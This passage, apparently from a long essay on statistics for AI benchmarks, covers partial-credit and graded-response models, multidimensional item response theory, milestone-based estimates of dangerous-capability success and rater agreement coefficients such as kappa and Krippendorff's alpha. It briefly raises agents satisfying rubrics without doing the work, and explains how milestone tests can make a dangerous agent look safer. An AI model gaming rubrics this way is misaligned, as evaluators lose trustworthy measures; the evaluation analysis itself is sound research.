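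The same model can also be used to calculate boundaries that are always in order. *Rasch-Andrich Thresholds and Rasch-Thurstone Thresholds* recommends combining the pairwise thresholds into cumulative ones, which can be defined as the abilities that give an even chance of scoring at least 1, at least 2, and so on. For the swapped task, these abilities are −1.06, 1.09 and 1.51.

The two-criterion rubric shows how disorder can arise without any fault in the scale. Its thresholds, −0.69 and −1.10, are disordered, as they would be whenever meeting one criterion multiplied the odds of meeting the other by more than 4. Independent criteria that each follow the Rasch model can't produce disorder. This follows from an inequality of Isaac Newton's that Verhelst and Verstralen use for a different purpose. When the score is the number of criteria met, disorder is therefore a reason to suspect that the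 criteria depend on one another.

One would expect the same pattern from raters who can't distinguish the middle grades of a scale and seldom use them. The thresholds look the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to read some responses to tell which has happened. If agents rarely get one criterion without the other, the scale is working, and merging scores would discard real differences. If the raters can't tell a 2 from a 3, merging the two loses little information.

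### Other models for graded scores

Andrich's *rating scale model* of 1978 is a restricted form of the partial credit model. Each task has one location, and all tasks share the same spacing between thresholds:

log[P(x) / P(x − 1)] = ability − (location of the task + offset x)

The thresholds −1, 0.5 and 2 correspond to a location of 0.5 with offsets of −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The location is the ability at which the lowest and highest scores, here 0 and 3, are equally probable. A second task with a location of 1.2 must have thresholds at −0.3, 1.2 and 2.7, because the offsets are shared. For 50 tasks scored 0 to 3, this model has 50 locations and three shared offsets, whereas the partial credit model has 150 separate thresholds. Sharing offsets makes sense when raters use one scale, such as poor to excellent, for every task. It makes less sense for checklists, since there is no reason to expect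 the distance between the second and third criteria to be the same on every list. Linacre shows in *The Partial Credit Model and the One-Item Rating Scale Model* that the two models are equivalent when there is only one task.

The *generalized partial credit model* goes the other way and adds a slope, or discrimination, for each task. Muraki, in *A Generalized Partial Credit Model*, published it in 1992:

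log[P(x) / P(x − 1)] = slope × (ability − threshold x)

A larger slope leaves the thresholds where they are but makes the probabilities change faster around them. At an ability of 0.5, doubling the slope of the example task raises the probabilities of scoring 1 and scoring 2 from 0.41 to 0.48 each. Muraki warns that slopes are directly comparable only between tasks whose thresholds are spaced the same way, because the spacing also affects how well a graded task separates systems.

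Fumiko Samejima's *graded response model*, from 1969, compares every score from x upwards with every score below x:

log[P(x or higher) / P(below x)] = slope × (ability − threshold x)

The probability of a single score is then found by subtraction, so P(2) is the probability of at least 2 minus the probability of 3. These thresholds can't be disordered. If the second were at 2 and the third at 0.5, a system with an ability of 0.5 and a slope of 1 would have a 0.18 chance of at least 2 and a 0.50 chance of a 3, which is impossible because a 3 also counts as at least 2. Ordered thresholds from this model are therefore not evidence that a rating scale works well.

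Tutz explains how the graded response model and the partial credit model are related. A score from 0 to 3 answers three yes-or-no questions: is it at least 1, is it at least 2, and is it 3? Applying the Rasch formula to each question over all attempts gives the graded response model with a slope of 1. Applying it to each question over only the attempts that scored at that level or one point below gives the partial credit model. "Threshold" therefore means something different in each model, and thresholds of −1, 0.5 and 2 give different predictions under the two models for a system with an ability of 0.5.

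| Model | What threshold x compares | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial credit | x with x − 1 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 1.50 |
| Generalized partial credit, slope 2 | x with x − 1 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 1.50 |
| Graded response, slope 1 | x or higher with below x | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 1.50 |
| Sequential | completing step x with stopping just before it | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 1.30 |

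Researchers can extend any of these formulas with further terms, such as one for the severity of the rater.

### Estimation and precision

Masters originally used maximum likelihood, which finds the abilities and thresholds that together make the observed scores most probable. Once the thresholds are known, the ability estimate is the value at which the expected total score equals the observed total. A system that scores 2 on the example task and attempts nothing else gets an estimate of 1.34. A system with full marks on everything or only zeros has no finite estimate, because raising the ability in the first case, or lowering it in the second, always makes the scores more probable.

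Estimating thresholds and abilities together leaves the thresholds somewhat biased when the number of tasks is fixed, no matter how many systems take part, because each new system adds another unknown ability. In the partial credit model, among systems with the same total score, the pattern of scores across tasks depends on the thresholds but not on ability, so a program can avoid this bias by estimating the thresholds first. This method doesn't work for the graded response model.

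Muraki's method works with unequal slopes. It assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution, which it represents by a grid of ability values. It starts with rough guesses for the slopes and thresholds, then uses each system's scores to calculate how probable each grid value is for that system. It sums these probabilities to get the expected number of systems with each score at each grid value. Then it adjusts the slopes and thresholds to fit those numbers, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

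Estimating every threshold requires data at every score level. Choi and colleagues fitted the graded response model to judges and point out that a judge who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale yields two thresholds instead of four. An AI benchmark with ten systems will often have the same problem, with tasks on which no system received a particular score.

The precision of an ability estimate depends on the *information* in the tasks. In the partial credit model, the information a task gives about a system is the variance of the score that the model predicts for it. The standard error is

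standard error = 1 / √(sum of the information over tasks)

For a system with an ability of 0.5, the example task has an information value of 0.61. A pass-or-fail task under the Rasch model has a maximum of 0.25, when the system has an even chance of passing. Ten graded tasks like the example estimate ability with a standard error of 0.40, compared with 0.63 for ten ideal pass-or-fail tasks. Matching the ten graded tasks would take 25 ideal pass-or-fail tasks.

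Reducing the same task's score to pass or fail also loses information. If only a 3 counts as a pass, the information falls from 0.61 to 0.23. A pass mark of 2 keeps more (0.47) because about half the attempts pass.

All of these figures assume that the model is correct. If raters assign the middle scores more or less at random, the extra grades add noise, not information. The figures are also misleading when a rubric lists the same requirement twice. If a response is equally likely to score 0 or 2, the variance is 1, so the formula gives the task four times the 0.25 of information that a single requirement can provide.

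### Scores that are fractions

Some graded scores are fractions, like MemoryArena's soft progress score. An evaluator could convert fractions back into counts, but a task with 25 criteria would then have 25 thresholds to estimate. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fit a single curve to each task instead. Apart from a constant that only changes the units, their formula is

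expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

For pass-or-fail data, the expected score is the probability of a pass. For a score q between 0 and 1, the program uses the same fitting rule that it would use for passes and failures, and looks for the values that maximize the sum of

q × log(expected score) + (1 − q) × log(1 − expected score)

This is a *quasi-likelihood*. It requires the curve for the expected score to be right, but not a model of how individual scores scatter around it. That scatter can vary greatly. If a system meets each of five criteria with probability 0.6, the variance of its fraction is 0.048 when the criteria are independent and 0.24 when they are always all met or all missed. Takayama and Shimizu therefore calculate standard errors from the scatter in the data rather than assuming the variance of a pass-or-fail score.

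The fractions in their study are the probabilities that language models assign to the correct option of a multiple-choice question, not rubric scores. In simulations that started with right-or-wrong scores from 100 models, adding probabilities from 50 more models improved the estimates for the questions slightly more than adding right-or-wrong scores from another 100. But adding right-or-wrong scores to a sample of probabilities at first made those estimates worse, because the method gives noisy and precise observations equal weight. The simulated probabilities were less noisy by design, so the size of the gain may differ for rubric fractions.

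Takayama and Shimizu then combined two public leaderboards for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. One leaderboard had probabilities and the other had right-or-wrong scores. For the 22 models on both, the right-or-wrong scores tended to give higher ability estimates. Much of the gap in average scores disappeared when the researchers marked each model's most probable option right or wrong.

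The two kinds of score have different expected values, which violates the assumption that allows the method to combine them. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every question averages 0.6 on one leaderboard and 1.0 on the other. With rubric scores, the difference is reversed. An agent that meets 60% of the criteria on every task has an average fraction of 0.6 but a success rate of zero, so treating the two as interchangeable would fit one curve to two different quantities.

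### Should the data fit the model?

The partial credit model gives every task the same slope, while the generalized partial credit model lets each task have its own. Psychometricians have argued about this choice for decades because they disagree about what a measurement model is for. The Rasch school treats the model as a standard that a good test must meet. As Sachdeva and Boudol explain, a poor fit is then information about the tasks, the raters or the trait, and not a reason to change the model. General item response theory treats the model as a description of the data, so an analyst who finds a poor fit looks for a better model.

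The main argument for the Rasch school is that equal slopes make comparisons between systems independent of the choice of tasks. Suppose system A scored 2 where system B scored 1 on 30 tasks, and the reverse on 10. Masters shows that the logarithm of 30/10, or 1.10 logits, estimates the difference in their abilities. The thresholds cancel out, as task difficulty does in the Rasch model. With unequal slopes, the result depends on the tasks. If A is one logit more able than B, the odds in the same comparison favor A by 2.7 to 1 on tasks with a slope of 1, and by 7.4 to 1 on tasks with a slope of 2.

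Equal slopes also justify reporting a total score. Stanford AIMS Lab proves that, among models in which success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, only the Rasch model allows the number of passes to replace the full pattern of passes and failures. Evaluators who report averages might as well test the Rasch model's assumption. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a project that searched nine benchmarks for questions violating it. In the best case, experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid, because of faults such as wrong answer keys and a grader that rejected "$7.00" when the answer was 7.

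General item response theory has the stronger case on fit, because the assumption of equal slopes can be tested against data and is often false. Muraki found that varying slopes fitted American mathematics test data better than equal ones, and the slopes in the safety benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues varied tenfold. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis, 121 of 270 high school mathematics questions had a slope of zero, so scores on them did not help distinguish the models. Choi and colleagues rejected the partial credit model for their study of judges because different wordings of the instructions might not be equally sensitive to quality.

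Removing tasks that don't fit the model changes what a benchmark measures. For example, a benchmark of data work no longer covers charts if its chart tasks are removed. Stanford AIMS Lab also warns that an analyst who deletes enough items can almost always get a good fit, even from random noise.

Estimated slopes bring a different problem, because they act as weights. In the generalized model, ability depends on the sum of slope × score, so three points count for 6 on a task with a slope of 2 but for 1.5 on a task with a slope of 0.5. These weights come from the pattern of scores in one sample of systems, not from how much anyone needs the work. A task has a high slope if it ranks the systems much as the other tasks do, even if all the tasks reward the same irrelevant habit.

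The choice between the two models should depend on the purpose of the analysis. If a benchmark's results will be reported as a plain average, analysts should test the assumption of equal slopes and inspect any task that violates it before deciding whether to delete it. If the aim is to predict scores or rank systems from an existing table, there is little reason to ignore slopes that clearly differ.

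As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, AI evaluators can also test the assumption directly, because repeated runs let them estimate a system's probability of success on each task. They could estimate the odds of neighbouring scores in the same way. Under equal slopes, the difference in log odds between two systems should be the same on every task, apart from sampling error. If the difference varies in size but always favours the same system, the ranking is sound, though the Rasch model's common unit is in doubt. If it favours one system on some tasks and the other on the rest, no single ability can rank the two systems, even if the model lets slopes vary between tasks.

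## Whether AI task results fit these models

Item response models make assumptions that agent benchmarks can easily violate. They assume that one trait explains which systems do well, that results on different tasks are independent for systems of equal ability, and that a task is equally hard for every kind of system. Estimating task difficulty also requires results from enough different systems.

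### One trait or several

A model with one ability per system can't describe two agents that each lead on a different kind of task. A *multidimensional* model gives each system several abilities and each task a slope for each ability:

log odds of success = slope 1 × ability 1 + slope 2 × ability 2 − difficulty

When tasks draw on more than one ability, a model with a single ability can rank agents in an order that depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose agent A has an ability of 2 at calculation and 0 at writing, and agent B has the reverse. A benchmark has 30 calculation tasks and 20 writing tasks, each with a difficulty of 1, a slope of 1 for its own ability and a slope of 0 for the other. On average, A passes 73% of the calculation tasks and 27% of the writing tasks, or 27.3 tasks in all, while B passes 22.7. With 20 calculation tasks and 30 writing tasks, B would lead by the same margin.

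*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, is a multidimensional model for auditing benchmarks. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure. The model found two traits, which Ai2 interprets as general reasoning and safety. Most benchmarks matched their stated purpose, but scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. A low BBQ score may therefore mean that a model failed to follow the question. XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look harmful, was split between the two traits.

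BenchMIRT predicted 79% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 70% for a simpler method that assumed a model does as well on each question as on the whole benchmark. But the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on held-out questions, so the extra trait helped explain the scores without improving the ranking. The traits also depend on which benchmarks are analyzed. These 16 consist of questions and prompts, so the result doesn't show how many traits agent tasks involve. Planning, tool use and writing might well be separate traits, and the ability to satisfy rubrics without doing the work could be another.

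The criteria within one rubric may also measure different things. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat each criterion as a yes-or-no item and estimate a single quality for each response. To test this, they hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. They measured success by the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. Among responses judged on the same criterion, the AUC was 0.66, and a plain average of the other verdicts did just as well. The criteria have something in common, but a single quality estimate leaves much of each verdict unexplained. Some of the remainder may be error by the judge.

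### A task with a blocked path

Psychometricians call the independence of items at a given ability *local independence*. A common check, Yen's Q3, takes the gaps between the observed and predicted scores on two items and correlates them across systems. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports an average Q3 of 0.004 on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and 0.002 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. After an adjustment, about 1% of question pairs on HellaSwag and 0.2% on GSM8K exceeded 0.20, a common warning level. The questions in these benchmarks are separate, so local independence has a good chance of holding. It is less likely to hold for checkpoints within one agent task.

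Suppose an agent has to pass five checkpoints: find a reporting date in an email, log in to a database, and then use the database to count customers, total the sales and list unpaid invoices. If it fails to log in, it can't pass the last three. It has a 0.5 chance of finding the date and a 0.5 chance of logging in. Once logged in, it has a 0.9 chance of passing each of the last three checkpoints, independently of the others, so its overall chance of passing each one is 0.45.

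If the five checkpoints were independent, the variance of the total score would be the sum of five separate variances:

0.25 + 0.25 + 3 × (0.45 × 0.55) = 1.24

The real variance of the score is 3.81, because the agent scores 0 or 1 whenever the login fails and usually 4 or 5 when the login succeeds. At this fixed ability, the correlation between any two of the last three checkpoints is 0.82.

An analyst who treats the checkpoints as five Rasch items would calculate an information value of 1.24 per task and, from ten such tasks, a standard error of 0.28. The variance is about three times what the analyst assumed, so the true standard error is about 0.50. The analyst would report a 95% interval of ±0.56 logits, when it should be roughly ±0.97.

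### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to treat the whole task as one item scored from 0 to 5. The task needs its own slope, as in the generalized partial credit model, where information equals the squared slope times the variance of the score. If every checkpoint follows a Rasch curve once the agent can attempt it, the expected score of the example task rises by 1.31 points per logit of ability. Dividing 1.31 by the score variance of 3.81 gives a slope of 0.34. The information is then 0.45, less than two independent pass-or-fail items at even odds would provide.

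The ordinary partial credit model fixes the slope at 1, which would give an information value of 3.81, a worse result than ignoring the dependence. This does no harm if every task in the benchmark is blocked in the same way, because the unit of ability shrinks to match. But if a benchmark mixes blocked tasks with ordinary ones, the blocked tasks would get far too much weight.

Another remedy adds a *shared task effect*, which raises or lowers a system's chances on all the criteria of one task together:

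log odds of meeting a criterion = ability + effect of this task on this system − difficulty

Educational testers use such models for groups of questions about the same reading passage. The program estimates how much the effects vary. If their standard deviation is 1 logit, the standard error of an ability estimate can't fall below 1 logit with one task or 0.32 with ten, however many criteria each rubric has. The model suits reports whose criterion scores rise and fall together for some general reason, such as a misread brief. It suits the database task badly because it spreads the dependence over all five checkpoints, including the email, and gives an agent that never logged in some chance of totalling the sales.

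A sequential model describes the blocking directly. It treats the last three checkpoints as unattempted after a failed login, so they contribute information only in the half of the attempts that reach them:

0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 × 3 × (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.64

| Analysis of the database task | Information per task | Standard error from ten tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five independent criteria | 1.24 | 0.28 reported, about 0.50 in reality |
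| One graded item with its own slope | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Sequential model | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The sequential model extracts the most information from the data, provided that the analyst knows which checkpoints block which. It would fail if an agent could bypass a checkpoint, for example by finding a copy of the sales records in a shared folder. The graded item is less precise but doesn't require knowing how the checkpoints depend on one another, so I would use it by default for rubrics with many interdependent criteria. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a formal test for cases where the dependencies are unknown, which checks whether a model would fit better if it allowed the unexplained parts of two items' scores to correlate.

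Evaluators who report plain averages can account for dependence between results in their intervals without an item response model. Rupawalla uses a *task-cluster bootstrap* for the banking benchmark. A program repeatedly draws 25 tasks at random from the benchmark's 25, allowing duplicates, keeps all eight attempts at each drawn task together, and recalculates the average. This method gives Gemini 4 Argon an interval of 0.363 to 0.662 for mean reward. Treating the 200 attempts as independent would give roughly 0.45 to 0.58, less than half the width. Keeping each task whole allows for dependence between its criteria as well as between repeated attempts.

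### Multiplying milestone success rates

A sequential model has trouble estimating the difficulty of late steps, since few agents reach them. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a method that avoids this problem by starting the agent partway through the task. They wanted to estimate the chance that an agent could complete a dangerous task, even if it never did so in testing. They divided the task into ordered milestones, ran the agent several times from the start of each milestone as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and multiplied the success rates:

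P(whole task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × P(milestone 3, given 1 and 2) × …

If an agent passes each of two milestones 5% of the time, it completes one attempt in 400, so 100 full attempts will probably include no successes. Attempting each milestone 100 times and multiplying the two pass rates gives an estimate of the completion rate with about a tenth of the variance.

Other researchers tested the method later that year on ten small computer tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 100 runs for each estimate. When a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell inside the method's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, as it usually would in practice, the estimates were too low because agents had found the answer by routes that the milestones didn't include. The interval then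 missed the true rate on seven tasks.

The estimate also depended on the starting point. On one task, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor work, and agents that continued from that work did badly at the second. Starting the second milestone from a human-written solution raised the overall estimate to 4.3%, when the true rate was 1%. The models tested are long out of date, but a stronger agent would probably find more alternative routes, which would make the underestimate worse.

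A more recent paper, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), shows that when an agent fails every milestone test, what an evaluator can conclude depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the evaluator wants to be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the evaluator can make this claim for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, the evaluator can make the claim for only 10. The limit is lower because an agent that keeps its progress can pass the milestones one at a time, with any number of failures in between, whereas one that starts again needs four successes in a row.

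Both figures also assume that success rates measured from prepared starting points are upper limits on the rates in real use, whatever has happened earlier in the run. The milestone tests can't check this assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example of why an upper limit on the average rate isn't enough. Suppose the agent succeeds at everything it tries in a tenth of campaigns and at nothing in the rest. Tests from fresh starts will find a 10% success rate at each of two milestones, and multiplying these gives a 1% chance of finishing. The true chance is 10%, so local dependence again distorts the estimate, making a dangerous agent look ten times safer than it is.

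### Whether difficulty is stable

A task's difficulty should be the same for every system, apart from sampling error, but agents differ in their tools as well as in their models. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split ability into one part for the language model and one for the *scaffold*, the software that supplies its tools and prompts:

log odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty

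The formula assumes that a scaffold adds the same number of logits to every model on every task. Ge and colleagues tested it by predicting results for combinations of model and scaffold that were left out of the fitting data, although each model and each scaffold appeared there in other combinations. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.930, compared with 0.852 for predictions from each task's average pass rate and 0.949 for a statistical model fitted to data that included the held-out results. The figures were similar for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal.

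So adding the two parts seems to work, at least well enough for prediction. An AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, though, so it can be high even if the probabilities are wrong. Ge and colleagues also warn that adding the parts may stop working as developers train models together with specialized scaffolds. If a model has learned to use one editing tool, replacing that tool could make editing tasks harder without affecting other tasks.

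Difficulty was harder to predict for a new benchmark. Ge and colleagues estimated it from task descriptions, tests, reference solutions and the state of the code. On two held-out benchmarks, their best predictions had AUCs of 0.70 and 0.74, compared with 0.91 for a model fitted to the actual results.

*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets task difficulty vary between agents during training. A language model summarizes each past run's goal, the files the agent explored, the edits it made and the path it took. A neural network converts the summary into a small adjustment to the task's difficulty and slope for that agent. New agents attempt only a selected tenth of the tasks, and the method estimates their ability from passes and failures, using the unadjusted difficulties. Across four versions of SWE-bench, predicted pass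 rates were off by 4.1 percentage points on average, and the predicted ranking was close to the true one (Kendall's tau of 0.89). The method beat earlier item response methods on all four versions, and scrambling the summaries made it less accurate.

How an agent works on a task therefore provides information that a pass/fail score leaves out. The program uses this information to calibrate tasks but gives no credit for partial progress.

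Differences in difficulty can be much larger between populations that have less in common. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), language models' ratings on items about computer skills made scanning for malware 1.77 logits harder than people's ratings did. The items were still in a broadly similar order, with rank correlations of 0.79 for PC skills and 0.68 for mobile devices. The models gave ratings rather than attempting the tasks, but the difference is a reason to check difficulties from human data before applying them to AI systems. Leaked solutions could cause a similar shift between old and new systems. If a task has a difficulty of 1 for older systems but −1 for newer ones trained on its solution, using the old difficulty would give the newer systems too much credit for passing it.

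### Few systems, and many of them related

Educational testers calibrate questions on thousands of pupils, whereas Duan and colleagues had between 14 and 70 agents per benchmark. For the largest set, they had only 14 agents from which to estimate four parameters for each of 2,294 tasks. The model's predictions can still be good, because errors on single tasks partly cancel when added up over hundreds of tasks. They don't cancel when an evaluator wants to know whether one particular task is faulty.

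With so few systems, many tasks will separate the strong from the weak perfectly by chance. The best-fitting slope is then infinite, since a steeper curve always fits better. A task that every system passes has no finite difficulty estimate for a similar reason. Fitting programs avoid infinite estimates by assuming in advance that extreme values are unlikely, so the estimate for such a task depends largely on that assumption.

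In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four estimation methods on simulated data, where the true abilities and difficulties are known. They based the simulations on six language model benchmarks and tested 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle the size gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few systems or when the systems' abilities weren't normally distributed.

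Current agents can easily present both difficulties at once. *CWE-bench* (2026) applies the Rasch model to 11 agents that each attempted 250 security tasks four times. The agents fall into three tiers, which is far from a normal distribution. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra form the top tier, and their intervals overlap. Because every agent attempted every task the same number of times, ranking them by estimated ability gives the same order as ranking them by pass rate. The model adds a common scale for tasks and agents. On that scale, 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) are above the strongest agent's ability, so even that agent would fail them more often than not. This helps in judging how much room the benchmark has left, which a table of averages would show less directly.

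Running the same agents more often doesn't solve the shortage of respondents. Takayama and Shimizu note that repeated queries to one language model reduce the noise in its results but don't add another independent respondent. A hundred runs can show that an agent passes a task 80% of the time, but not whether the task is easy or just suits that agent. Takayama and Shimizu's standard errors for the items also assume independent respondents, but models from one family may share training data and tendencies. If six of 11 agents use the same underlying model, the estimated difficulties will partly describe that model's weaknesses, and the standard errors won't reflect this.

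### Partial-credit models and agents

All of the agent studies above fit models to passes and failures. Searches of recent preprints found no study that measures agents by fitting a partial-credit model to their task scores. Ge and colleagues name the partial credit and graded response models as future work. Among the nearest examples, the graded response model of Choi and colleagues measures responses rather than systems, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) treats language models as the respondents but gives them questionnaires rather than tasks.

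The shortage of systems would make such a study difficult. If the 250 tasks of *CWE-bench* had scores from 0 to 5, the partial credit model would have to estimate 1,250 thresholds from 11 agents. The rating scale model would need only 255 task parameters, but a convincing study would have to test its assumption that all tasks share the same spacing between thresholds. The study would also have to predict the scores of agents left out of the fitting, and do so better than a plain average. BenchMIRT beat a plain average for single answers but not for rankings.

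When a dozen agents have all attempted the same tasks, it is probably safer to report each agent's average score, with an interval computed by resampling whole tasks, than to fit an item response model. Item response models become more useful when agents have attempted different tasks.

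## Agreement between raters, and what they leave out

Plain averages and item response models both use the raters' verdicts, so a different rater could produce a different result. The usual check is to have two raters score the same responses and calculate how well they agree. Several coefficients measure agreement, and they can give very different values for the same verdicts.

### Percent agreement and kappa

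*Percent agreement* is the share of verdicts on which two raters agree. Suppose two raters read the same 100 reports and decide whether each meets a criterion. In both cases below, they agree on 90 reports.

| Case | Both accept | Both reject | Only the first accepts | Only the second accepts | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skewed | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 90% | −0.05 |
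| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.80 |

*Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement with the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater accepted the same number of reports but picked them at random. In the balanced case, each rater accepts half the reports, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80. In the skewed case, each rater accepts 95% of the reports, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. The observed agreement of 0.90 is slightly lower, so kappa is −0.005 / 0.095, or −0.05.

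In practice, verdicts are often skewed toward one answer. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three language models judged research plans. They agreed more than 90% of the time on whether a plan was free of ethical problems, but kappa was below 0.25 because nearly all the plans were ethically sound.

### What a low kappa shows

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, and researchers still disagree about whether the problem lies with the raters or the coefficient.

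Critics object that kappa depends on the sample as well as on the raters. Suppose two raters each give the correct verdict 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. If half the reports really meet the criterion, kappa is 0.81. If 95% of them do, kappa falls to 0.45, although the raters are just as accurate. As AI systems improve and more of their responses pass, kappa can therefore fall without any change in the grading. The chance baseline is also artificial, because raters who read every report don't accept them at random.

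The argument for kappa is that the 90% agreement in the skewed table is less impressive than it looks. A rater who accepted every report unread would agree with either rater 95% of the time, more often than the two agree with each other. The two raters also never agree on a rejection, so their ratings would be of little help in finding the failing reports.

I think each side is right about a different use of the ratings. The low kappa hardly matters for estimating the overall pass rate, which both raters put at 95%. It is a fair warning when the aim is to identify which reports fail, but it is weak evidence that the raters are bad at this, because they rejected so few reports. If both raters had rejected two of the 90 reports that they both accepted, kappa would have been 0.23. The same change in the balanced table would make almost no difference to kappa.

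Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, recommend reporting percent agreement and kappa together, along with the four counts. They surveyed 24 papers on language-model judges and found that the papers often reported agreement without the information needed to interpret it, such as how the analysts treated ties and abstentions. They also show that on yes-or-no verdicts five popular coefficients (Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, phi and the Matthews coefficient) have the same value, so reporting more than one adds no evidence.

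Readers need the counts because the coefficients don't show which way the raters differ. Suppose that in the balanced table the first rater accepts all ten disputed reports. The second rater is now more severe, but agreement is still 90% and kappa is still 0.80. Phi, the ordinary correlation, rises to 0.82. Rao and Callison-Burch show that kappa is closer to zero than phi whenever the raters' pass rates differ, so a gap between the coefficients is a sign of unequal severity.

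### Ordered scores and missing ratings

Cohen's kappa counts every disagreement equally, which makes little sense for ordered scores. In an earlier example, a severe rater gave four reports 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, and a second rater gave them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The raters are always one point apart, but because they never award the same score, percent agreement is zero and Cohen's kappa is −0.23.

*Quadratic weighted kappa* uses the squared difference between the two scores:

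weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference observed / average squared difference expected by chance)

The observed average squared difference is 1. If the two raters' scores were paired at random, the average would be 3.5, so the coefficient is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71. Squaring makes a three-point disagreement count nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. It also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, which is as debatable here as for partial credit.

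*Krippendorff's alpha* has the same form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The analyst chooses a measure of disagreement to suit the type of score. For unordered categories, any difference counts as 1. For ordered scores, the measure uses ranks, and for scores with equal steps, it uses squared differences. Alpha works with any number of raters and allows missing ratings. The raters need not have scored the same responses, and every response with at least two ratings is included. For yes-or-no verdicts, alpha is almost identical to kappa when the raters have equal pass rates.

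The *intraclass correlation* is reliability, as defined earlier, calculated from the raters' scores. Of the two values already worked out for the four reports, 0.77 is the version for *absolute agreement*, which counts differences in the raters' severity as error, and 1.00 is the version for *consistency*, which ignores them.

| Coefficient | Value for the four reports | Suitable for |
| --- | --- | --- |
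| Percent agreement | 0% | Any verdicts, alongside a coefficient that allows for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | Two raters, yes-or-no criteria or unordered categories |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 | Two raters, ordered scores |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.71 | Two or more raters, any scale, missing ratings |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 | Numerical scores whose level matters |
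| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | Numerical scores when a constant difference between raters doesn't matter |

Quadratic weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement differ here only because there are just four reports. With many responses, they are practically equal.

*SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of scientific conversations, matches the coefficient to the scale, using Cohen's kappa for yes-or-no outcomes, quadratic weighted kappa for an ordered score and a rank correlation for continuous ones. A rank correlation can also help explain a low alpha. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges had an alpha of only 0.42 on one measure. Judges who differ only in severity would still put the responses in a similar order, but the rank correlations were about as low as the alphas, so severity alone does not explain the disagreement.

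### Ties and abstentions

Agreement also depends on how the analyst treats responses that a rater didn't clearly accept or reject. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example of 100 verdicts in which a human and a judge can each answer "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess". Excluding every verdict on which either abstained leaves 70 and gives a kappa of 0.42. Treating abstentions as "unmet" gives 0.39, and treating them as a third category gives 0.37. The 0.42 describes only the verdicts that both raters decided, so it should always be reported with the share of verdicts it covers.

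*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compares 21 judges with human preferences between pairs of answers. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points lower than the share of exact matches. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but ties may explain much of it. The share of exact matches leaves out pairs that the human called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, matched the human 85% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51. If the human verdicts were spread evenly over the three outcomes, as Norman and colleagues suggest, chance agreement would be one third, and a kappa of 0.51 would mean 67% agreement over all pairs. The treatment of ties would then account for about half of the 34-point gap.

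### Figures from current benchmarks

Benchmarks with yes-or-no criteria often report *macro F1*. For each verdict, F1 is

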